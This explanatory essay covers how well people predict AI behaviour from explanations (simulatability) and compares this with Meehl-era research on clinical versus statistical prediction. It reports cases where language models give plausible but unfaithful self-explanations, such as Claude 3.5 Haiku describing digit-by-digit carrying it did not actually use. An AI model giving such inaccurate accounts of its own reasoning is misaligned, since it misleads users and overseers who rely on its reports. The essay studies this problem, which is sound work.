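# How well people can predict AI behavior from explanations, and what research on clinical judgment says about it

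## The task of predicting an AI system from an explanation

Simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict an AI system's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation of the system. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that aims to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, use this measure to grade explanations. If people predict the system better after reading an explanation, they have presumably learned something from it. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied a similar task in which a clinician reads a case file and predicts what a patient or prisoner will do.

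In one trial from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, that people there do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader who has seen all this then has to predict GPT-4's answer to a changed question, whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. Anyone who relies on the explanation will predict yes, but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was factually correct and coherent, but it still misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

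Here, GPT-4 is the target model, the system whose behavior someone is trying to predict, and the reader is the predictor. A formula or a second AI model can also be the predictor, and costs far less than recruiting people. The trial is a counterfactual simulation, because the reader saw one question with its answer and then predicted the answer to an altered question. In forward simulation, the predictor sees only an input and predicts the target model's output. Forward tests usually start with some teaching. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the predictor reads a description of the task, studies examples with the target model's outputs and sometimes explanations of them, and then predicts the outputs for new examples. The predictor sees no explanations at that last stage, because an explanation of the case being predicted would often reveal the answer.

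The predictor has to match the target model whether the model is right or wrong. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, stressed this in their instructions to 28 volunteers, who guessed how a "robot" (GPT-4 again) would answer follow-up questions. Volunteers had to guess the robot's answer even if they thought it was unreasonable. They chose yes or no even if they had no idea, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a sentence or two on how they made the guess.

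Chen and colleagues allowed their annotators to call a question unpredictable, but the annotators disagreed about when to do so. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the follow-up question asked whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation showed how the model would approach this question, while others pointed out that it didn't mention turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation, combined with common sense, implied one. Predictors who may skip hard questions face an easier test than those who must always guess, so scores from the two designs are not comparable.

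### Kinds of explanation

Experiments differ in the kind of explanation they give the predictor. Suppose a model reads a short description of a patient and judges whether the patient has heart disease, as language models did in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). A feature attribution would list the parts of the description that most influenced the judgment, such as age and type of chest pain, often with a weight for each. A prototype explanation would show an earlier patient whose case the model treats as similar. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes rarely suffice and that people also need to see the cases the prototypes fail to capture. A concept-based explanation translates activity inside the model into ideas that people can recognize. *Limitations of Automated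 Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation of this kind for a model that sorts biographies by profession. For the class "dentist", it consists of words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S."

Language models can also explain themselves in prose. These self-explanations include step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers, and justifications, which it writes afterwards to defend its answer. Chen and colleagues guessed that reasoning written before the answer would reveal more about how the model reached it, but the order made little difference in their experiments. The difference was large in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), where an AI predictor improved several times as much with step-by-step reasoning as with justifications.

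### Faithfulness, plausibility and trust

An explanation can help a reader predict a model without describing how the model works. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a study that traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Although this account leaves out how the model found the sum, a reader who believes it will still predict Haiku's answers to other sums, as long as Haiku adds correctly.

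What it lacks is faithfulness, a close match between the explanation and whatever determined the output. Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four conditions:

- Each step has to matter causally. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its negation, the step was idle.
- The conclusion has to depend on the stated reasoning, and not on something unstated such as a hint planted in the prompt.
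- The explanation has to be complete, in that it includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- The reasoning has to be sound by the usual standards, such as logic.

The fourth condition, soundness, is hard to reconcile with the others, because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly would have to contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still count soundness among the jointly necessary conditions.

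Faithfulness does not guarantee simulatability either. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining the target model with its weights, the numbers that define its computation. The weights are perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use them to predict the model's behavior.

Some researchers nevertheless tie faithfulness closely to prediction. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by how much the explanation helps. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is human. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, pointed out that such tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they share a reasoning process. They left open whether this assumption is valid.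 Haiku's arithmetic looks like a counterexample, since carrying digits and consulting a rough table produce the same totals. Successful prediction is still some evidence of faithfulness, but the evidence is weaker when more rival accounts of the model would have led to the same predictions.

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. The one about the BLT was plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are both plausible and unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads an algorithm's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and mistakes it for the algorithm's actual reasoning.

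Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that a user's trust in a model can mean confidence that it will perform well, a feeling of ease with it, or a willingness to hand over control to it. When users hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it errs only where people also err, handing over control adds no errors.

An explanation can help users judge when to trust a model without containing any information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would rely on the model when it is correct and do better at their task, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. A user's success at a task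 with an AI system's help is therefore poor evidence that the system's explanations are faithful.

Researchers often ignore these distinctions. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that involve step-by-step reasoning. In 217 of them, a main method or a safety argument relied on treating the written reasoning as an account of the model's real computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

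### Where the test came from

Lipton used "simulatability" in a strict sense, calling a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. A short decision tree meets this definition, but a sufficiently deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules does not, and Lipton argued that either could be less transparent than a compact neural network. No current language model comes close to meeting it. A looser definition from the same year, which Poché and colleagues credit to Kim and colleagues, requires that a user be able to "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Later experiments adopted this definition, which requires the user to predict the output but not to carry out the calculation.

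In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) turned the idea into a program of experiments. They complained that researchers judged interpretability on the basis of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought the best test was to watch experts do the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. Because that is slow and expensive, they also proposed simplified tasks that laypeople could do instead, including forward and counterfactual simulation.

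In their counterfactual task, unlike the one in the Casablanca trial, the person saw an input, an output and an explanation, and had to say what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the result, because this was easier to do at scale than asking for creative answers. Later studies have largely followed them. The revised task is arguably weaker, because a person guessing between two outputs will be right half the time, whereas naming a change that would alter the output takes some idea of where the model switches from one output to the other.

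Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped for a measure of an explanation's quality that did not depend on the application or on whether the model's answer was correct. They were concerned that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down everything that fairness requires, so people need a way to check a system's reasoning in cases that tests can't cover. Hase and Bansal treated the ability to predict a model as a sign that a person understands why it produces its outputs. Chen and colleagues hoped that people with an accurate mental picture of a system would know its limits and avoid relying on it too much.

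It was unclear from the start how a score on a simplified task relates to any of these benefits. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed what a simple task must contain to preserve the essence of the real one as an unsolved problem.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

Suppose the target model answers yes to seven of every ten follow-up questions. The base rate of yes, or how often it occurs in this group of cases, is then 70 percent. Someone who always predicts yes will be right 70 percent of the time without reading the explanation. If someone who does read it scores 72 percent, that is little evidence that the explanation helped.

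Accuracy also ignores how sure the predictor was. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the forecasts prove right: of all the forecasts that a well-calibrated person makes with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent come true. The usual way to grade forecasts that come with probabilities goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a dispute, by then more than fifty years old, about how to score weather forecasts. For yes-or-no events the Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

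B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to yes in case i, and xᵢ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if no. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who gives 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Three hypothetical people predict the answers to the ten questions above. The first reads no explanations, knows only the base rate, and gives yes a probability of 70 percent each time. The score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10, or 0.21. The second reads the explanations, gets eight answers right, and is completely certain about all ten. Each of the two mistakes adds a full point to the sum, so the score is 0.20, barely better than the first person's. The third makes the same ten guesses with 80 percent confidence in each and scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.16. The second and third people are equally accurate, so the third scores better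 only because of better calibration.

Most simulatability experiments do not collect the data this calculation needs. Hong and Roth's 1-to-5 ratings can show whether people feel more confident with an explanation than without one, but measuring calibration would require first deciding what probability each rating stands for.

### The reader and the clinician

Someone who predicts GPT-4's behavior from its explanation is making what psychologists call a clinical prediction, a forecast reached by informal judgment. The reader has a question, an answer, a few sentences of reasoning, general knowledge and perhaps some experience with chatbots, but no rule for combining them. A psychiatrist forecasting whether a patient will relapse also has no rule for combining an interview, test scores, a history and memories of similar patients. Both are predicting a system whose behavior is too complicated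 to calculate. In mechanical prediction, by contrast, a fixed rule always turns the same data into the same answer. Simple rules have usually matched or beaten experts, which is a reason to wonder how well readers of AI explanations use what they read.

The written comments that Hong and Roth collected look a lot like clinical prediction. Some volunteers reasoned that a similar question would get a similar answer. One volunteer, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive detail that has no real bearing on the robot's next answer can lead a person away from a correct guess.

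The comparison is imperfect, partly because an AI system can answer the same question repeatedly, while a patient leaves the hospital once. If a patient relapses when the psychiatrist predicted otherwise, nobody can tell whether the psychiatrist misjudged the case or the patient had bad luck. Running an AI system repeatedly makes it possible to tell. Mayne and colleagues, who used five language models as predictors, ran two of their target models repeatedly to find each one's most common answer to each question. They then calculated how well an ideal predictor would have done by always naming that answer. It would have eliminated 77.8 percent of the errors that the real predictors made without explanations for Qwen3-32B, and 91.0 percent for gemma-3-27B. The remaining errors come from the target model's own inconsistency, and no explanation could have prevented them. The actual explanations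 eliminated only about 35 percent of errors for both models, so inconsistency accounts for only some of the errors that remained.

Repeated queries also make it possible to change one detail of a case and keep the rest the same, which a clinic or parole board can't do with real people. The same researchers describe a language model that reaches opposite verdicts on two heart patients who differ only in age, so age must have made the difference.

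The other difference is that a language model will explain every answer it gives, and an experimenter can swap that explanation for someone else's. Patients explain themselves too, and Lipton doubted that people's explanations of their decisions shed much light on how their brains work. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Depending on the family of target models, self-explanations eliminated between 30 and 36 percent of the predictors' errors, and the replacements eliminated between 28 and 33 percent. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They do seem to contain some information about the model that outsiders lack, but most of the help came from information that another model could supply just as well.

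## What studies of clinical judgment found

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which turned scattered comparisons of experts and formulas into a field of research. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates its central question as whether a clinician judging informally or a statistical rule predicts a person's outcome more accurately when both have the same fixed set of data and only a few outcomes are possible. Meehl answered that the rule would never do worse.

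That answer is narrower than it seems, because Meehl had in mind specific outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release or whether a depressed patient would attempt suicide without hospital care. For open-ended questions, he considered clinical expertise indispensable. The data could include interviews, life histories and test scores, as long as someone could convert them into a form that a rule could process. Meehl was most interested in actuarial rules, which are mechanical rules based on how often an outcome occurred in past cases. (An income limit for a tax credit is mechanical but not actuarial.) Clinicians and rules then both had to make many forecasts, and were compared on their average accuracy.

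Many simulatability experiments nearly meet these conditions. Volunteers guessing GPT-4's answers choose between yes and no, and the researchers score many guesses together. The explanations are written in prose. No rule could have processed prose in 1954, but a language model now can.

Meehl also separated how people gather data from how they combine them. A psychologist can interpret test scores by judgment, and a clerk can enter a nurse's remark that a patient seems "withdrawn" into a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) illustrates this with a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 weighted ratings, some as impressionistic as whether a patient's character was more "anal"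 or "oral". Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. Across five categories of outcome combined, the scale was right for about 81 percent of 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff were right for about 45 percent. The ratings were the kind of inference that the psychiatrists made every day, so their observations were useful, but the psychiatrists were much worse than the scale at combining such observations.

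The same distinction applies to someone reading an AI system's explanation. A low prediction score may mean that the explanation contained little information, or that it contained plenty and the reader combined it badly. Clinical research mostly concerns the second possibility.

### From one parole board to 136 studies

The earliest comparison that Meehl found was a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board. Burgess listed 21 factors, including a prisoner's age, type of offense, past offenses and work history. He scored each factor 1 if favorable and 0 if not, then added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

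Those men were at the extremes, where forecasting is easiest. Burgess also compared the count with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. The count forecast success for any man with at least ten favorable factors. Recht gives these results:

| Predictor | Forecasts of success that proved right | Forecasts of violation that proved right |
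|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl describe the study differently, with three psychiatrists who were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure. They also say the sample was 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and attribute the common figure of 1,000 to an error in Meehl's book. In both accounts, the count predicted violations at least as well as the psychiatrists did. The count also made a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided. Skipping cases should have helped the psychiatrists, just as being allowed to call a question unpredictable helps someone guessing GPT-4's answers. Burgess did not adjust any weights to fit the results, so hindsight explains little of the count's accuracy.

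Meehl had about 20 such studies by 1954. He scored one as a win for the clinicians, but later critics corrected its statistics, and the formula then matched or beat the clinicians in all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest collection, with 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The forecasts included types of jaundice, success in military training, bankruptcies and football games. For each study, the researchers took the median difference between the two methods and called the result decisive only if that difference was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored mechanical prediction, 64 were ties, and 8 favored the clinicians. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate. In other analyses of the same studies, mechanical prediction was substantially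 better in 33 to 47 percent of them, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006. According to Recht, statistical methods did better in 52 percent of the 48 comparisons in their strictest sample, clinical judgment did better in 10 percent, and the two performed comparably in 38 percent. The average gain in accuracy from statistical methods was 13 percent. The two meta-analyses cover overlapping decades of research and presumably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

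These numbers are easy to overstate because nearly half of the 136 studies were ties, and a study could count as a tie despite a gap of several percentage points in either direction. Grove and Meehl thought that ties should count in the formula's favor because formulas cost less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas don't always save money. A commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30 per patient in 1996, while most clinicians whom Grove and Meehl had watched could interpret the test in 10 to 40 minutes, which would cost $5 to $20 at a wage of $30 an hour.

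Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. This is plausible, though eight studies are too few to reveal much of a pattern even if one exists.

### Experience and extra information

The people in the 136 studies ranged from novices to highly trained medical specialists. Neither years of experience nor years of education made a real difference to how well they did compared with the formula. Nor did extra information make them as accurate as the formula. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than they did.

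Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study by Sarbin in which college counselors and an equation each predicted the grades of incoming students. The equation used only a college aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both, along with notes from a preliminary interview, tests of interests and personality, further aptitude scores, and an eight-page form about topics such as siblings, hobbies and whether there was a quiet place to study at home. They also interviewed each student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women but less accurate for men, for whom the equation accounted for 8 percent more of the variation in grades.

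In a 1965 study by Goldberg, judges who learned the right answer immediately after each of 861 judgments still did not come close to the accuracy of a formula that combined four scores from a personality test. Grove and Meehl found the evidence on feedback mixed overall. Where feedback helped, it brought the weaker judges closer to the better ones but did not make the better ones more accurate than the formula. Most practitioners get little systematic feedback, so their long experience may not have taught them much about forecasting, and the counselors might have improved if they had learned which forecasts were wrong. Someone predicting a language model can also learn the right answer within seconds, but Goldberg's result is a reason not to expect too much from this feedback.

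Some clinicians replied that the averages did not apply to them. Grove and Meehl answered with a hypothetical case in which 20 studies tested a total of 100 clinicians, and one or two of the clinicians beat the formula. They argued that a clinician who had never tracked their own accuracy would have no good reason to claim to be one of those few.

### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht explains these results more generally by arguing that scoring forecasts by their average already favors the statistician. His argument bears on an old dispute about whether statistics apply to individuals. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to the inference that, if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Allport thought that person was certain either to reoffend or not to, because of causes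 in that person's own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to similar complaints in medicine that, if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either.

Recht leaves the metaphysics aside and looks at the scoring. Suppose that each case has some recorded data, a forecast p, and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule S(p, y) gives each forecast a penalty, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty over all N cases wins. Under Meehl's conditions the forecast may depend only on the recorded data, so two cases with identical data must get the same forecast. We can therefore sort the cases into groups with identical data. Let group g contain n_g cases, let q_g be the share of them in which the event happened, and let p_g be the forecast that they all received. The average penalty is then

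Average = Σ (n_g / N) × [q_g × S(p_g, 1) + (1 − q_g) × S(p_g, 0)]

where the sum runs over the groups. Each forecast p_g appears in only one term of the sum, so we can find the best forecast for each group separately. Inside the brackets the only fact about the group is q_g, its outcome rate. Once we have chosen a scoring rule, the best forecast for a group depends on that rate and on nothing else about the people in it.

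If 40 of 50 parolees with identical records complete parole, the success rate is 0.8. Under the Brier score, forecasting a probability p of success for each man gives an average penalty of 0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × p² = (p − 0.8)² + 0.16. The best forecast is therefore 0.8 for every man, with a penalty of 0.16. A parole officer who is certain that all 50 will succeed gets a penalty of 0.20. If the score is plain accuracy, the best policy is to predict success every time, which is right for 40 of the 50. Mayne and colleagues constructed an ideal predictor that applies the same idea to a single question asked many times, always predicting the target model's most common answer.

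Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition", and coins the term "metrical determinism" for the way a choice of metric determines the best procedure. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove that conclusion, because the best forecasts it identifies depend on the actual outcome rates. Recht acknowledges that nobody knows these beforehand. Past rates are a good substitute if new cases resemble old ones and each group is large enough for its rate to be reliable.

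The groups are often far too small. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow about two million different records, and he had 3,000 parolees, so most of the possible groups were empty. Burgess avoided this problem by treating men with the same total as alike, whatever their particular records. Recht's derivation doesn't guarantee that such a count will come closer to the true rates than a psychiatrist's hunches. Researchers had to test the method to find out that it usually does.

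The derivation also assumes that the clinician uses only the recorded data, but in most of the studies clinicians had more information, which can make a forecast better than the best one based on the record alone. Suppose an interview could divide the 50 parolees into 30 who will all succeed and 20 of whom half will fail. An interviewer who forecast a 100 percent chance of success for the first group and 50 percent for the second would get a penalty of 0.10, well below 0.16. Sarbin's counselors had a similar opportunity and didn't manage to use it. Although the scoring determined what a winning forecast would look like, clinicians could have won under it, so their failure to produce better forecasts is a real finding about human judgment.

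Statistics can inform a prediction about a single case, even a unique one. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one loaded chamber and a revolver with five. The prisoner would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he will play only once. Grove and Meehl concede that it is harder to decide which statistics to use, because a person belongs to many groups with different rates. Meehl's probability of dying within the year could be estimated from the rate for 75-year-old men, but his damaged heart valve raised it and his daily five-mile walk lowered it again. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised choosing the narrowest group with enough cases for a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree, so someone still has to decide how narrow the group should be. Recht's derivation assumes that this decision has already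 been made.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which method looks better. In medical diagnosis, a prediction rule that calls more patients healthy spares people unnecessary treatment but may miss more disease. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to where each draws the line between sick and healthy. If so, the better method for a given disease depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the benefit of a correct diagnosis. A doctor who orders tests too readily by one standard may be more worried about missing a disease.

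### The broken leg

Clinicians often notice things that no formula includes. Meehl gave the best-known example, in which a sociologist's equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the movies this Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is immobilized in a hip cast. It would then be sensible to ignore the equation. Cases like this are called broken-leg cases, meaning that a rare fact missing from the formula justifies departing from its forecast. Each such fact may be too rare for a researcher to include, but there are so many different ones that together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

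Meehl replied that someone has to record how often clinicians are right about exceptions too, and he ended his book with the words "always the actuary will have the final word". A clinician who says "this one is different" has made a forecast, and we can count how often such forecasts prove right. If they have been right less often than the formula, we should ignore the clinician's feeling that this case is an exception.

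Grove and Meehl argued that existing studies already contain most of the information needed to count how often clinicians are right when they depart from a formula. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no forecasts and disagree on 20. They are right or wrong together on the other 80, so any difference in accuracy comes from the 20 disagreements. If the clinician is right in 12 of those, the formula is right in 8, and the clinician makes four more correct forecasts overall. Because clinicians are hardly ever more accurate overall, Grove and Meehl concluded that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistaken. The studies that ended in ties support only the weaker conclusion that the departures did about as much good as harm.

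But a clinician may disagree with a formula without having spotted anything unusual. Many disagreements, perhaps most, arise because the clinician weighs the same facts differently from the formula, and inconsistently from case to case. Suppose four of the 20 disagreements involve real broken legs, and the clinician is right in all four but in only five of the other 16. The clinician is then right nine times and the formula 11. A clinician who departed from the formula only in those four cases would get four more cases right than the formula. One who followed the formula in those four cases but kept weighing the rest informally would get six fewer right.

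Grove and Meehl recognized this possibility and called it a very important research question, but they knew of no study that had addressed it. If research bore it out, they wrote, clinicians should learn that the formula generally does better than they do, and override it only when the reason is very clear. They pointed out that the professor's cast is an unusually favorable example, because nobody can mistake it and everyone knows that it keeps people at home. A therapist who senses that a patient has started to recover may be wrong about that, and also about how it affects the chance of relapse. Later experiments on people who override formulas bear on how well a policy of overriding only in very clear cases would work.

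### Outcomes, records and aging formulas

Critics have complained that the studies reduce complicated lives to a few categories. Meehl largely agreed about the limits, and in 1957 and again in 1986 he rejected the conclusion that clinicians should be replaced. Recht worries that, in practice, institutions reshape decisions so that a formula can make them. A judge or family doctor may consider benefits that the scored outcome leaves out, and practitioners who routinely defer to software may lose their expertise. These are good reasons for caution about using formulas, but they don't change the findings about accuracy. The restriction to a few outcomes matters more for AI systems, because evidence about yes-or-no forecasts may not carry over to predicting what an AI agent will do over a long task with thousands of possible actions.

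The recorded outcome can also be a poor measure of the real one. A parole file contains only the violations that somebody detected. In Wittman's study, hospital staff judged how well the treatment had worked, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier forecasts influenced those judgments, which would have inflated the psychiatrists' score. Even so, the formula predicted better than the psychiatrists did. In other settings, errors in the record could favor the formula. If police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others, a formula fitted to arrests will predict police attention as well as crime, and both will count toward its measured accuracy. Burgess had hoped that the count would make parole fairer and more generous by limiting the discretion of biased officials. Critics of its modern successors doubt that predicting who will reoffend helps to explain or reduce reoffending.

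A related objection is that a clinician's job is to understand patients, not to forecast what they will do. Grove and Meehl called this argument immoral, since patients and taxpayers pay for good decisions, and they doubted that such understanding improved the forecasts. Researchers who use prediction to test explanations of AI systems usually hope that understanding and accurate prediction go together. Burgess's count is a difficult case for them because it forecast parole outcomes about as well as the psychiatrists did, without any theory of why people reoffend.

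To keep the comparisons fair, Grove and colleagues excluded studies in which the clinicians and the formula made predictions about different people, and comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to answer. Some critics still thought the clinicians should have been better trained before being tested. Grove and Meehl replied that this was a double standard, because anything clinicians learned from their mistakes could also be used to improve the formula, which would then apply it consistently.

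The most practically important objection to formulas is that they go out of date. Grove and Meehl answered that a changing world misleads clinicians too, since their habits also come from past cases, and that a clinic could check a formula by tallying its hits and misses over a few hundred patients. They knew of no general finding about how long a formula stays accurate. Recht is more concerned, noting that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays, while some medical risk scores stay in use unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. A formula fitted to one language model's answers, or what a person has learned from using that model, might go out of date even sooner, since developers release new versions every few months.

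## Why simple formulas outperform the experts they copy

A formula derived entirely from an expert's judgments can predict more accurately than the expert. Both use the same facts and give them roughly the same weight, so the formula's advantage must come mostly from applying those weights more consistently. This helps explain why clinicians did so poorly in the studies that Meehl and Grove collected. It also suggests what an explanation of an AI system would have to change to help its readers.

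### The lens model

Psychologists usually make this comparison with the lens model, which they developed from the work of Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. The judge can't observe the outcome and has to infer it from cues, such as symptoms or test scores. The outcome depends on the cues in one way and the judge's prediction depends on them in another, and the judge is accurate to the extent that the two match. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used an equation for this that Tucker had published in 1964:

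r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

To calculate the terms, a researcher codes the cues as numbers and fits two weighted sums of them to the same set of cases. One sum comes as close as possible to the actual outcomes, and the other comes as close as possible to the judge's predictions. The symbols then have these meanings:

- r is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score 0.
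- Re is how predictable the outcome is from the cues (e stands for environment). It is the correlation between the outcomes and the sum fitted to them.
- Rs is how predictable the judge is from the cues (s stands for subject). It is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the sum fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the two sums. It equals 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the environment does.
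- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of the outcomes and of the predictions that the sums fail to reproduce. It is positive if the judge has some valid insight that a weighted sum misses.

Suppose that Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If we replace the judge's predictions with the weighted sum fitted to them, Rs becomes 1, because the sum reproduces its own predictions perfectly, and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. G stays at 0.9 because the weights still reflect all of the judge's mistaken beliefs about the cues, so the whole gain comes from applying the same policy to every case.

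The judge can still be more accurate than the model if C is large enough. The model's accuracy minus the judge's is G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²). In this example that is about 0.22 − 0.43 × C, so C would have to be above 0.50.

Researchers usually call Rs "consistency", which is slightly misleading. Rs falls when a bored, tired or distracted judge rates the same case differently on different days, but it also falls when a judge consistently applies a rule that isn't a weighted sum of the cues, such as treating a high score as alarming only in young patients. If the rule is right, it raises C, but if it is wrong, the model predicts better without it. Some of a model's advantage may therefore come from discarding bad theories rather than from removing noise.

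Judgmental bootstrapping replaces judges with models of their own past judgments. It is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Goldberg imagined a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide but only occasionally learns what happened. The center would know too few outcomes to fit a formula to them, but it could fit one to the psychologist's ratings.

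### Clinicians against models of themselves

To test whether this works, Goldberg needed a task with known outcomes, so he reanalyzed data Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read 861 psychiatric patients' personality-test profiles, each made up of 11 scores, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed the difference lay in complicated patterns among the scores. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should have done badly.

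The average clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the average model's correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the clinician they came from, and no clinician beat their model by a sizable margin. The best clinician reached 0.39 and the best model 0.43. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so no weighted sum of the test scores could have done much better.

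The lens equation shows why the gain was only 0.03. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Inconsistency, in the broad sense of Rs, therefore lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 0.07, the difference between 0.68 × 0.46 and the same product multiplied by 0.77. The last term of the equation added back nearly 0.05, apparently because the clinicians saw something in the profiles that a weighted sum misses.

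Testing a model on the same patients used to build it might make it look more accurate than it is, so Goldberg built models from part of the data and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. When he used only a tenth of the profiles to build them, 72 percent of the models still beat their clinicians on the other nine-tenths. The clinicians were most accurate on a set of 200 profiles from one site. All 29 models beat their clinicians on that set, but Goldberg had built them from the same profiles. When he built them from only 33 of those profiles, 62 percent beat their clinicians.

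Goldberg took the result as support for other researchers' idea that people tend to form a sensible strategy and then fail to follow it. If so, the model works because it captures the expert's knowledge without the unreliability. The next test provided evidence against this explanation.

### Random and equal weights

If a model of an expert succeeds because it captures expertise, it should predict better than a model with arbitrary weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a comparison of this kind that Dawes and Corrigan made in 1974. They put the cues on a common scale, decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome, and then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each of five data sets. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the outcome.

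| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
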